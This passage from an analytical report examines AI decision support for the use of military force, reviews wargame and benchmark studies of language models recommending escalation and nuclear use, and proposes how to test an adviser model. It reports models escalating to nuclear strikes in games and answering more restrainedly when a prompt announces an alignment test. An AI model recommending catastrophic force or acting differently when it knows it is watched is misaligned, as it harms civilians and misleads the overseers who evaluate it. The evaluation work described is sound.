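The study concerns air strikes near villages during a war, so it can't show whether a strike would make a rival government back down. The effect may not hold for other insurgencies either, since Dell and Querubin cite research on Chechnya in which insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that had been shelled. Researchers are unlikely to find equally clear causal evidence on the resort to force, because no rounding rule determines whether a president starts a war.

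### What the datasets can tell a government

Political scientists have compiled large records of real interventions. *Assessing Trade-Offs in U.S. Military Intervention Decisions* (Frederick, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2021) covers 286 crises and wars since 1945 in which the United States might plausibly have intervened, whether or not it did. The study distinguishes seven options: staying out, or sending a small, medium or large force either early or late. If the cases were divided evenly, there would be about 41 for each option, and only about 20 for each option against each type of opponent once staff separated weak opponents from strong ones.

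Frederick and colleagues doubted that any single method would be enough, so they added 45 short case studies, partly to separate the effects of a decision from the reasons behind it. They also wrote four detailed accounts of what might have happened if the United States had chosen differently, such as by staying out of the Korean War. These accounts are still guesses, but a reader can dispute each step, which is much harder to do with a single percentage from a model.

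Other findings are hard to turn into advice because they are only associations. RAND's *Limited Intervention* reports that sending at least 1,000 soldiers into a conflict between a government and rebels roughly doubles the probability of a negotiated settlement, but that no number of foreign troops secures victory. It also finds that wars with foreign intervention last 50 to 60% longer. That is a reason to stay out if intervention prolongs wars, but not if governments intervene mostly in wars that were going to be long anyway.

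The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* raises a similar problem. The study examined more than 100 cases since the Cold War, according to a discussion of it at Brookings (2020). It found that military pressure was less likely to work when the United States had also imposed sanctions, and suggested that sanctions might make Washington look unwilling to fight. Another explanation may be that governments impose sanctions on the targets least likely to give way. A system that relied on the first explanation would advise against sanctions before a military threat, and could be wrong.

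The probability of success also depends heavily on the aim. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan built a model from 122 conflicts since the Second World War. Nextgov's *Computer Model Predicts Outcomes of Wars* (2007), published during the Iraq War, reported that the model gave the United States a 93% chance of success in the 1991 Gulf War but only 26% in Iraq. An army can drive another army out of Kuwait by force alone, but Sullivan explained in the University of Georgia's *Power play* that keeping a new Iraqi government in power also required the population's support. If a system had been asked in 2003 only whether the invasion would remove Saddam Hussein, it could have given a high probability and been right.

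Neither of Sullivan's percentages is much of a test of predictive accuracy, because the outcome of the Gulf War had been known for 16 years and the result of one war can't show whether 26% was correct. *Who Wins?* (Sullivan, 2012) gives advisers a more useful figure: the five most powerful states failed to achieve their main political objective in almost 40% of their military operations against weak opponents since 1945. A vendor who promises a 95% chance of success against a weak opponent has to explain why this case is so much easier than those were.

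The usual measure of relative military power predicts how militarised disputes end barely better than guessing does. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, used machine learning on the same data to build a measure about ten times better. The new measure may still leave a lot of error. If the old one removed 1% of the error from guessing, for example, the new one would remove about 10%. It also predicts how disputes ended given what governments actually did, not what another choice would have achieved.

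*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* re-examined four papers that claimed machine learning predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. All four had data leakage, where information that a model shouldn't have gets into its training or testing. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Another used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once the errors were corrected, machine learning did not do substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four.

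### What simulations and wargames add

A simulation can try every option in the same crisis, which is impossible in a real one. Deeks and colleagues hoped that machine learning would improve wargames, in which people usually play the adversary, by modelling the adversary's capabilities and past behaviour. They compared this to software that had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, and imagined a system that would run through millions of possible attacks and responses. Go has complete rules and a clear winner, but nobody knows how a rival government decides whether to give in, so a simulation's designers have to assume rules for that decision.

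In the running example, striking a rival that was about to attack has a loss of 30. Suppose this figure comes from a simulation in which the rival gives up after the strike 60% of the time, for a loss of 10, and otherwise retaliates, for a loss of 60. If the designers had assumed 40% instead of 60%, the loss would be 40. Reinforcing would then have a lower loss than striking whether the rival was going to attack (35 against 40) or not (5 against 50), so the strike could not rank first at any probability of attack.

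Running the simulation 10,000 times wouldn't help check the prediction. The rival would give up in close to 60% of the runs because the designers set that probability, so the narrow margin of error would show only that the program worked as designed.

*IFPV* (2026) tests military plans against a simulated opponent designed to react to each plan rather than follow a fixed script. It models movement, weapon range, the chance of a hit, suppression and damage. These factors matter in a battle, and engineers can measure some of them, but a crisis simulation would also have to model how a rival's leaders respond to being attacked.

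Choosing the option with the best simulated result introduces another error. Suppose three options each have a true success rate of 50%, and the simulation is equally likely to report 40% or 60% for each. At least one option will show 60% in seven out of eight crises, so the top option will usually look better than it is. If software drafts fifty such options, the top one will almost certainly be overrated.

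It is also easier to check a simulation against expert opinion than against events. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that 47 experts gave 100 scenarios from its wargame model an average of 8.1 out of 10 for plausibility. Great-power conflict scored highest, although there are very few recent wars of that type to compare the scenarios with. The paper also states that every type of conflict exceeded a target of 8.0, but one scored 7.9. Experts may find a scenario plausible simply because it matches what they already believe, which a surprise attack by definition does not do.

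In a more relevant test from the same paper, the model played the adversary in 50 historical scenarios, and the researchers compared its moves with the real adversary's. This kind of test is more useful than a plausibility score, provided the model's training data didn't include accounts of what happened.

Wargames with human players have their own weaknesses. An umpire often decides what each move achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) cites an article that calls this job the "Diabolus in Machina" (devil in the machine) of war gaming. The designers also decide which moves are available and how much of the harm to people the players see. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted games are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical consequences. If Emery is right, a ranking based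 on such games could reflect how the designers presented the war as much as how leaders would behave in a real war.

Wargames are most useful for finding possibilities that the staff missed. A player might respond to a blockade by seizing an island that nobody had thought about, and the staff could then add that outcome to their calculations. But if three games out of ten end in escalation, that doesn't mean a real crisis has a 30% chance of escalating.

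### Renic's argument

Renic doubts that AI can improve judgements about success and escalation, both of which come from principles of the just war tradition. Under the principle of reasonable prospect of success, a state shouldn't start a war it is unlikely to win, because even a just war ruins innocent lives. The principle of probability of escalation counts against limited force, such as a drone strike or a special forces raid, when it is likely to lead to open war. Both principles seem suited to machine prediction because they depend on how likely an outcome is. A machine can analyse far more data than a human staff can, and isn't driven by revenge, fear or groupthink.

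But Renic thinks this hope is largely misplaced, partly because there is no common measure of success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A system can't learn a general success rate from past wars unless someone has decided what success meant in each. Morale, will and luck also affect who wins, and a model may give them too little weight because they are harder to count than tanks and budgets.

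Renic's deeper worry is that a percentage will distract leaders from asking what the war is for. He argues that NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt and that a decision-support system would surely have predicted it. But the country then disintegrated politically. He thinks success must include a just peace, and that what counts as one and what is worth sacrificing for it are moral and political questions.

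On escalation, he worries about action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. Football goalkeepers show it when they dive for a penalty instead of staying where they are. Software that keeps suggesting actions to a leader under time pressure could strengthen this tendency.

The Libyan example is a weaker argument against prediction than it seems. If the ranking had listed "the regime falls and the state survives" separately from "the regime falls and the state collapses", officials would have had to consider the aftermath and assign it a loss. Software could require this step, which a rushed meeting might skip. But someone has to think of the second outcome before the software can include it, and its probability would be estimated from only a handful of cases.

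### Compared with human judgement

Leaders who go to war without software are also making predictions. Renic himself calls the human record "dismal", because governments have always tended to overestimate their chances of victory and underestimate the cost. Experts can also underestimate a country's chances, as many Russian and Western experts did in February 2022 when they expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. So poor data and unmeasurable morale are reasons to reject software only if people cope with them better than software does.

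*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) provides some evidence of how well national security officials judge probabilities. Nearly 2,000 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the probability that various statements were true. When they said 90%, the statements were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They were even more overconfident on forecasts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

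A system wouldn't need to be very accurate to beat the officials. But they were answering a survey, mostly about current facts, and had less reason to be careful than they would before a war. The study also cites research on 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which were underconfident overall. It would be fairer for a vendor to compare software with a trained staff that has time to argue than with officials' quick guesses, which are easier to beat.

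Even brief training can improve probability estimates. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). They still did worse than if they had always said 50%.

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. When the researchers gave different groups opposite versions of the same question, the average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. Before a strike, a staff could check for this by asking half its members for the probability of success and the other half for the probability of failure. If the answers are 70% and 45%, they add up to 115%, and the adviser knows the wording has influenced at least one of them. The same check works on a chatbot if the staff asks each version in a separate conversation.

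Better predictions could still lead to more failed wars, so comparing the accuracy of people and software doesn't answer Renic's whole argument. Suppose leaders who rely on their own judgement use force twice in 20 years and fail once. If software halves the failure rate to 25%, and the leaders become confident enough to use force six times in the same period, they would fail 1.5 times on average and fight four more wars.

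Software might not have this effect. RAND's *Why U.S. Military Interventions Fail and What to Do About It* (2023) finds that American decision-making already has a strong bias towards intervention, and that in many cases the United States could probably have achieved its goals without intervening. A system that fairly estimated the results of restraint might reduce that bias, while one trained to imitate past decisions would probably copy it. *Prediction and Judgment* argues that good data and clear human judgement become more valuable as prediction becomes easier, which fits Renic's advice to protect time for deliberation even if that slows decisions.

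In the peacetime contest between a ministry's analysts and its software, both could predict the outcome of every option, but the ministry could score only the predictions for the option it chose. For minor decisions, the ministry could get around this by making some choices at random. If officials don't mind whether a patrol ship sails this week or next, they could toss a coin and record how the rival reacts in each week. After enough patrols, they would know whether the analysts or the software predicted the rival's reactions better. This would be evidence about cause and effect, though a rival that tolerates patrols may react very differently to an air strike.

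## Testing whether a language model leans toward force

A language model leans toward force if it recommends more force than the evidence and the government's own losses justify. With the original losses in the running example, reinforcing is the best option at a 70% chance of attack, so a model that receives those figures and recommends striking first leans toward force. A model that recommends waiting at a 95% chance of attack leans toward restraint, which could also be disastrous.

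Most experiments measure how often a model chooses force in an invented crisis with no agreed right answer. A high rate might mean that the model leans toward force, or that the researchers wrote crises in which force made sense. Researchers can learn more by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the model's answer changes, or by giving human experts the same crisis and comparing their answers with the model's.

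### The first wargames

Rivera and colleagues (2024) designed a wargame that later studies adapted. A language model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, starting from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and ran each simulation ten times.

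*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all the models escalated early and that none de-escalated over the course of a game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, however, that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were statistical outliers, though most of the models produced some.

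An average escalation score may not distinguish a usually peaceful model that makes a rare catastrophic choice from one that is mildly aggressive every day, though an adviser would worry about them for very different reasons. One nuclear attack adds as many points as 30 peace offers subtract, so the two models could have the same average.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the humans. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes the original wording, which is weaker: the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". This finding is a good reason to test a model before using it, but it doesn't show that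 models are generally more aggressive than experts.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement.

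The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number hidden from the models, such as 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack.

Claude reached 450 or more in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the program sometimes simulated accidents by replacing a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. The menu also offered eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them.

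Press accounts differ on whether Payne's figure of 95% refers to nuclear strikes or nuclear signalling, and the paper uses it for both. It reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95% of games. It later reports that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use", which it defines as any action at 450 or above.

That definition is too broad, because two of the actions above 450 are threats. One targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other prepares a strike as a last warning. The 95%, presumably 20 of the 21 games, may therefore include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a side apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody used one later in them, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81%,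 which is still very high.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline in the story and could last 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory did. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
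| Median of the highest level reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

The rules help explain this. A side that is behind can wait as long as there is another turn. On the last turn, waiting means certain defeat, so no gamble can lead to a worse result in the game. In one game, the two sides were competing for mining permits that would expire on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was losing on that turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. This was a sensible move under the rules, but a real government would much rather lose mining permits than start a nuclear war.

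However, the deadline games also had more alarming stories. In one, an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the models' government faced destruction and they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games could therefore have mistaken it for a reliably cautious model. Because the other two models hardly changed, the games don't show that deadlines make language models aggressive in general.

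### Asking models for advice

A staff officer would normally ask a model for advice, not put it in charge of a country. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested that advisory use more directly. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. For those 76, each model recommended one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

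Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. All eight models chose the two nuclear options well below the combined 40% rate expected from random answers. But an adviser who consulted GLM-4.7, which recommended nuclear threats most often, would still see that recommendation in about one in five escalation answers.

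Touchent also had models act as advisers, but got very different results. Nine models advised an invented country in the last round of a game. Only their country had nuclear weapons, the opponent couldn't retaliate, and launching them always won. The prompt stressed that the leadership expected to win and didn't mention civilians. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was about to win without it. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90% of runs when its side was losing and never otherwise.

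GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in expert-written crises | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader in a game | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader in a game | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser in a game that launching always wins | 93–100% of runs |

Payne's figures may include threats, and a game with many turns offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, the gap between the two adviser tests is very large. A vendor could accurately cite the first row to argue that GPT-5.2 is safe, and a critic could just as accurately cite the last to argue that it is reckless.

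### Which facts sway a model

In another kind of experiment, researchers vary individual facts of a crisis. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a leader and rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. The experiment used five crises loosely modelled on wars of this century. Each crisis had seven facts that could take one of two values, such as high or low domestic support, which gave 128 combinations per crisis and 640 in total. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times, for 64,000 answers.

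The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. High domestic support raised the score by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. The costs of war had less influence. International condemnation lowered the score by 9 points, the invader's military deaths by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian deaths by 6. A closing window of opportunity made almost no difference.

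The small effect of civilian deaths may be less alarming than it looks, because the gap between the two values tested varied from fact to fact. Civilian deaths rose from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000, while the invader's own deaths rose from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000. A larger increase in civilian deaths might have had a larger effect. The influence of domestic support is a stronger reason for concern, because a staff officer who mentioned a favourable opinion poll could get a more warlike answer even though nothing about the rival had changed.

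In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) used a simpler version of the test with 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated each of 32 combinations of five facts ten times. The average willingness to start a war was 20.7 out of 100. The chance of success was the most influential fact for 17 of the 20 models.

Chupilkin then repeated the experiment but told the models, in one extra sentence, that it was a test of their alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 27 to almost zero. Civilian deaths now had the most influence on 12 of the models, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support had less influence than before. The relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A vendor who announces a safety test in the prompt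 may therefore get much more restrained answers than a staff officer would, though Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

### Where a lean can come from

A model learns from its training text which responses usually follow which situations. Payne suggests that Cold War writing about usable tactical nuclear weapons may be one reason the models used them so readily. Later training matters too. GPT-4-Base escalated most in Rivera's wargame, and it was the only model that hadn't been trained further on human ratings of its answers.

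Touchent found a difference between languages that may also come from training text. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. The reasoning in Japanese often included moral consequences that the prompt had left out. Touchent suspects the reason is that Japanese text about nuclear weapons contains more about their victims. But the models' developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check this explanation or Payne's.

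The role a model is given in the prompt also affects what it recommends. Payne's models received a leader's biography along with the facts, and one of the two leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of escalation answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In one small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

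An earlier benchmark, Critical Foreign Policy Decisions, produced a different pattern. It tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Elbaum and Panter report that the models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so an adviser can't assume that a model will be cautious or aggressive on behalf of a particular country.

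The options offered limit what a model can recommend. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to the escalation questions. Those answers usually combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the arms control questions, which otherwise offered only cooperating or not, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A staff that offered only those two choices might wrongly conclude that a model would recommend against arms control.

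Finally, a language model's answer depends partly on chance. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Unlikely answers appear more often at high temperatures, while a model set near zero almost always gives its most likely answer.

### The same crisis, asked again

A language model can give different advice when asked exactly the same question. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, some runs recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons and others did not. That share was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

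A model can be more consistent than others without being more cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, though only in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations depended more on chance, since 78% of them came from questions where other runs had recommended something else. A staff officer who asked DeepSeek once could have received any of these answers, with no sign that the next run might contradict it.

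Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that rewording a military crisis can also change a model's decisions. In their own benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no significant effect on the other five models. But a threat to a country's survival is arguably new information, so this isn't a pure test of wording.

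In one of Touchent's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a side that was already winning and recommended launching in 40% of English runs. The figure rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, although the instruction contained no information about the crisis. People are often advised to ask a model to show its reasoning, which can make an answer easier to check, but here it also made the model much more likely to recommend launching.

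### How far the results apply to real advice

Playing a leader isn't the same as advising one, and none of these studies gave a model the same crisis in both roles. But the results don't suggest that the role explains very much. Chupilkin's 20 models all played leaders and were mostly reluctant to start a war, while several of Touchent's adviser models recommended a nuclear attack almost every time.

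The rules of the games probably matter more. In Payne's games, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions, so a concession would usually have lost territory. Threats against cities also had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded nuclear use. The absence of concessions may reflect this scoring more than how the models would advise a government that wanted to end a crisis. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move to find out which models would still not launch.

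The results are relevant despite this objection, because a real prompt can also reward force. An officer might ask how to "win" a confrontation, or give the model a score that counts only enemy losses. The games suggest that some models would pursue such a goal without weighing it against the harm it could cause.

Companies also keep replacing the models that researchers test. The models in Rivera's wargame are long out of date, and GPT-5.2 is no longer the newest version. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which better reasoning didn't reduce the risk of catastrophic choices. Chupilkin's 2026 experiment shows that newer models can still be very sensitive to a single sentence.

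Their average willingness to go to war was lower than GPT-4o-mini's had been in 2025, but the crises were different, so this isn't evidence of a trend. Models of the same generation can also differ widely. In one crisis that Chupilkin used in 2025, GPT-4o-mini averaged 32.7 and the larger GPT-4o averaged 2.1. A model's score, good or bad, is therefore a poor guide to how its replacement will score.

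The most hopeful objection is that simple instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter tested this in a version of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate easily. They used only the calm starting situation and ran each version ten times:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
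| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across all ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

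Their experiment shows that a model's tendency to escalate can change. But it covers only one small model, and the score doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims or even defended itself. A country that offered peace talks every day while a neighbour occupied it would score extremely well. An instruction that always pushes toward restraint could also give bad advice when an attack is coming.

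Lowering the temperature has a different drawback. It can hide disagreement between runs that might have made the staff think again. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 60% of runs and reinforcement in 40%. At a temperature near zero, it would probably recommend the strike every time, which would make the advice look more reliable. Low temperature reduced escalation in the wargame because Mistral's most likely answers happened to be less violent than its unlikely ones.

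### A test that an adviser could commission

An adviser could commission a test of the exact system that the staff will use, because published results can't settle most of these questions. The test would use the same model, instructions, documents and temperature, since changing any of them could change the advice. Experts would write ten crisis scenarios relevant to the country and keep them secret, to keep them out of a model's training data. The model's list of options should include talks, a request for more intelligence, and space to propose something else. The order of the options should change from run to run.

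Each crisis would then come in eight versions, which combine three changes:

- **Wording.** A second writer describes the same facts in different words. Someone else checks that no fact has changed.
- **Sides.** The two countries swap names, but their forces and actions stay the same. A model that recommends force for one country and talks for the other is reacting to the name.
- **Deadline.** Half the versions say that the minister wants an answer by six o'clock. This deadline changes nothing about the rival, unlike a warning that the rival's missiles will be ready by then, so it shouldn't affect the recommendation.

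Five runs of each version would be too few. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 5% of the time, the chance of seeing that recommendation at least once is 23% in five runs and 95% in 60. Running 80 versions 60 times each produces 4,800 answers, a small fraction of the number Jensen and colleagues collected.

Human experts should answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and they list this as work for the future. Forty experts could each answer one version of every crisis, so that nobody would see the same crisis twice. That would give only five expert answers per version, but 200 with a deadline and 200 without. These invented results show why the comparison is useful:

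| Change | Model recommends force | Experts recommend force |
|---|---|---|
| First wording → second wording | 22% → 38% | 28% → 30% |
| Country A → country B | 29% → 31% | 27% → 31% |
| No deadline → deadline | 12% → 48% | 25% → 33% |

The deadline quadruples the model's rate of recommending force, while the experts' increase of eight points could be due to chance. The wording also affects the model much more than it affects the experts. Swapping the countries makes little difference to either. The overall rates don't show these differences. They are 30% for the model and 29% for the experts, so a vendor could cite them to claim that the model matches human judgement.

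If the swap did change the model's recommendations substantially, the experts' answers would help to interpret the change. The experts might also recommend different policies for the two countries, for good reasons such as different alliances. But agreement with the experts wouldn't prove that the model was right, because experts can share a mistake.

The test should therefore include a few questions whose answers the model can calculate. The model would receive the table of losses from the running example and a probability of attack, and would have to recommend an option. If it recommended striking first at a 70% probability of attack, a difference of opinion about the crisis could not explain the error. The model might be bad at arithmetic rather than lean toward force, and asking it to show its calculation would help to distinguish these explanations.

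The prompts shouldn't mention a test, given what Chupilkin found. The testers could add the sentence about alignment to a few versions of the prompt to measure how much it changes the answers. They could also score more than escalation, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* does by adapting Rivera's design to measure legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

If the model fails only when there is a deadline, the staff could leave deadlines out of their questions or add an instruction to consider de-escalation. Either change creates a slightly different system, so the testers would have to repeat the test. They should also repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model, which may happen without notice if the staff use it through the supplier's own service.

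## Choosing when the probability cannot be verified

A government can test its warning system and language model thoroughly and still not know whether a reported 70% chance of attack should be 40% or 90%. It has to choose an option anyway. Depending on the crisis, this uncertainty can barely affect the choice or determine it.

### Probability and confidence

A probability is an estimate of the chance that something is true. Intelligence analysts use "confidence" to mean how sound they think the basis for that estimate is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election, either because a rigorous study shows that the race is even or because the analyst knows nothing about it. Similarly, one AI system might base a 70% chance of attack on dozens of intercepted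 orders, and another might base it mainly on how often the rival has attacked before.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think even "confidence" is too vague, because it can refer to how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, or how far new information might move the estimate. These matter for different reasons. Unreliable evidence makes it harder to justify killing people, just as a court won't convict someone on hearsay even if the jurors are convinced. How far new information might move the estimate matters when deciding whether to act now or wait.

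In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant the judgement was 90% likely to be true, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that figure. An adviser who sees "high confidence" beside an AI system's recommendation should find out what the phrase means before giving it any weight.

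### The odds on bin Laden

In spring 2011 US officials suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama had to decide whether to send in special forces, and his advisers gave him very different estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collected the figures from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most officials said about 80%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Some went as low as 40% or 30%. The journalist Mark Bowden, whose book supplied many of these figures, put the lowest estimate at 20% in an interview published by BTPM (2012).

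The officials had seen largely the same evidence. Morell told Obama that counterterrorism officers trusted their judgement because of their recent successes, while his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and summed it up as "50-50".

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have used a weighted average. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seemed equally plausible, the average would be 69%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" that had orders to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight. In a WUSF interview (2014), Friedman said that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates. The team leader who gave the 95% estimate may also have been too attached to his own team's work. Without the highest and lowest estimates,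 the average is 70%, so the result doesn't depend much on how one treats the extremes.

The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks this misreads Obama. In his view, "50-50" was an admission that Obama would have to decide without knowing who was in the compound, not a probability of 0.5. Obama's own account gives some support to both readings. In *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (The American Presidency Project, 2011), he called it "a 55/45 situation", which sounds like a probability, but then explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there.

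Either way, Obama ordered the raid, so a figure of 69% would probably have led to the same decision. He told CBS that his greatest concern was whether the soldiers could get in and out safely. He said landing troops was riskier than some of the alternatives, but would let the United States prove it had found bin Laden and limit the harm to a residential neighbourhood. Sending soldiers also made the uncertainty about the target less dangerous than bombing would have, because they could spare a stranger they found in the house.

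Averaging is also appropriate only when the advisers have the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who each start with a 5% chance that a state will attack its neighbour by the end of the year. One learns that the state is secretly importing arms and raises the figure to 30%. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Averaging gives 35%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. A staff that averages the outputs of two AI systems could make the same mistake if one system uses satellite images and the other uses intercepted messages.

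### When the exact figure hardly matters

In the running example, the expected loss is 60*p* for waiting, 5 + 30*p* for reinforcing and 50 − 20*p* for striking first. Suppose the adviser accepts the losses behind these formulas but thinks *p* could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.95. Reinforcing is best from about 0.17 to 0.90. Waiting is better by half a point at 0.15, and striking is better by 2.5 points at 0.95, so reinforcing is never more than 2.5 points worse than the best option in this range. Officials who disagree about whether *p* is 0.40 or 0.80 can therefore choose to reinforce without settling the argument.

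A government can also compare the options by their regret, without using *p*. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same situation. For example, if the rival is going to attack, waiting leads to a loss of 60 and striking to a loss of 30, so the regret from waiting is 30. Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

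| Option | Most it can fall behind the best option if *p* is between 0.15 and 0.95 | Regret if the rival will attack | Regret if it won't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 26 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reinforce | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strike first | 38 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Reinforcing is best under this rule too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the rule to compare climate policies across 100 model structures and parameter values. It sums up the approach in two questions: "what happens if we are wrong?" and "how much better could we have done?"

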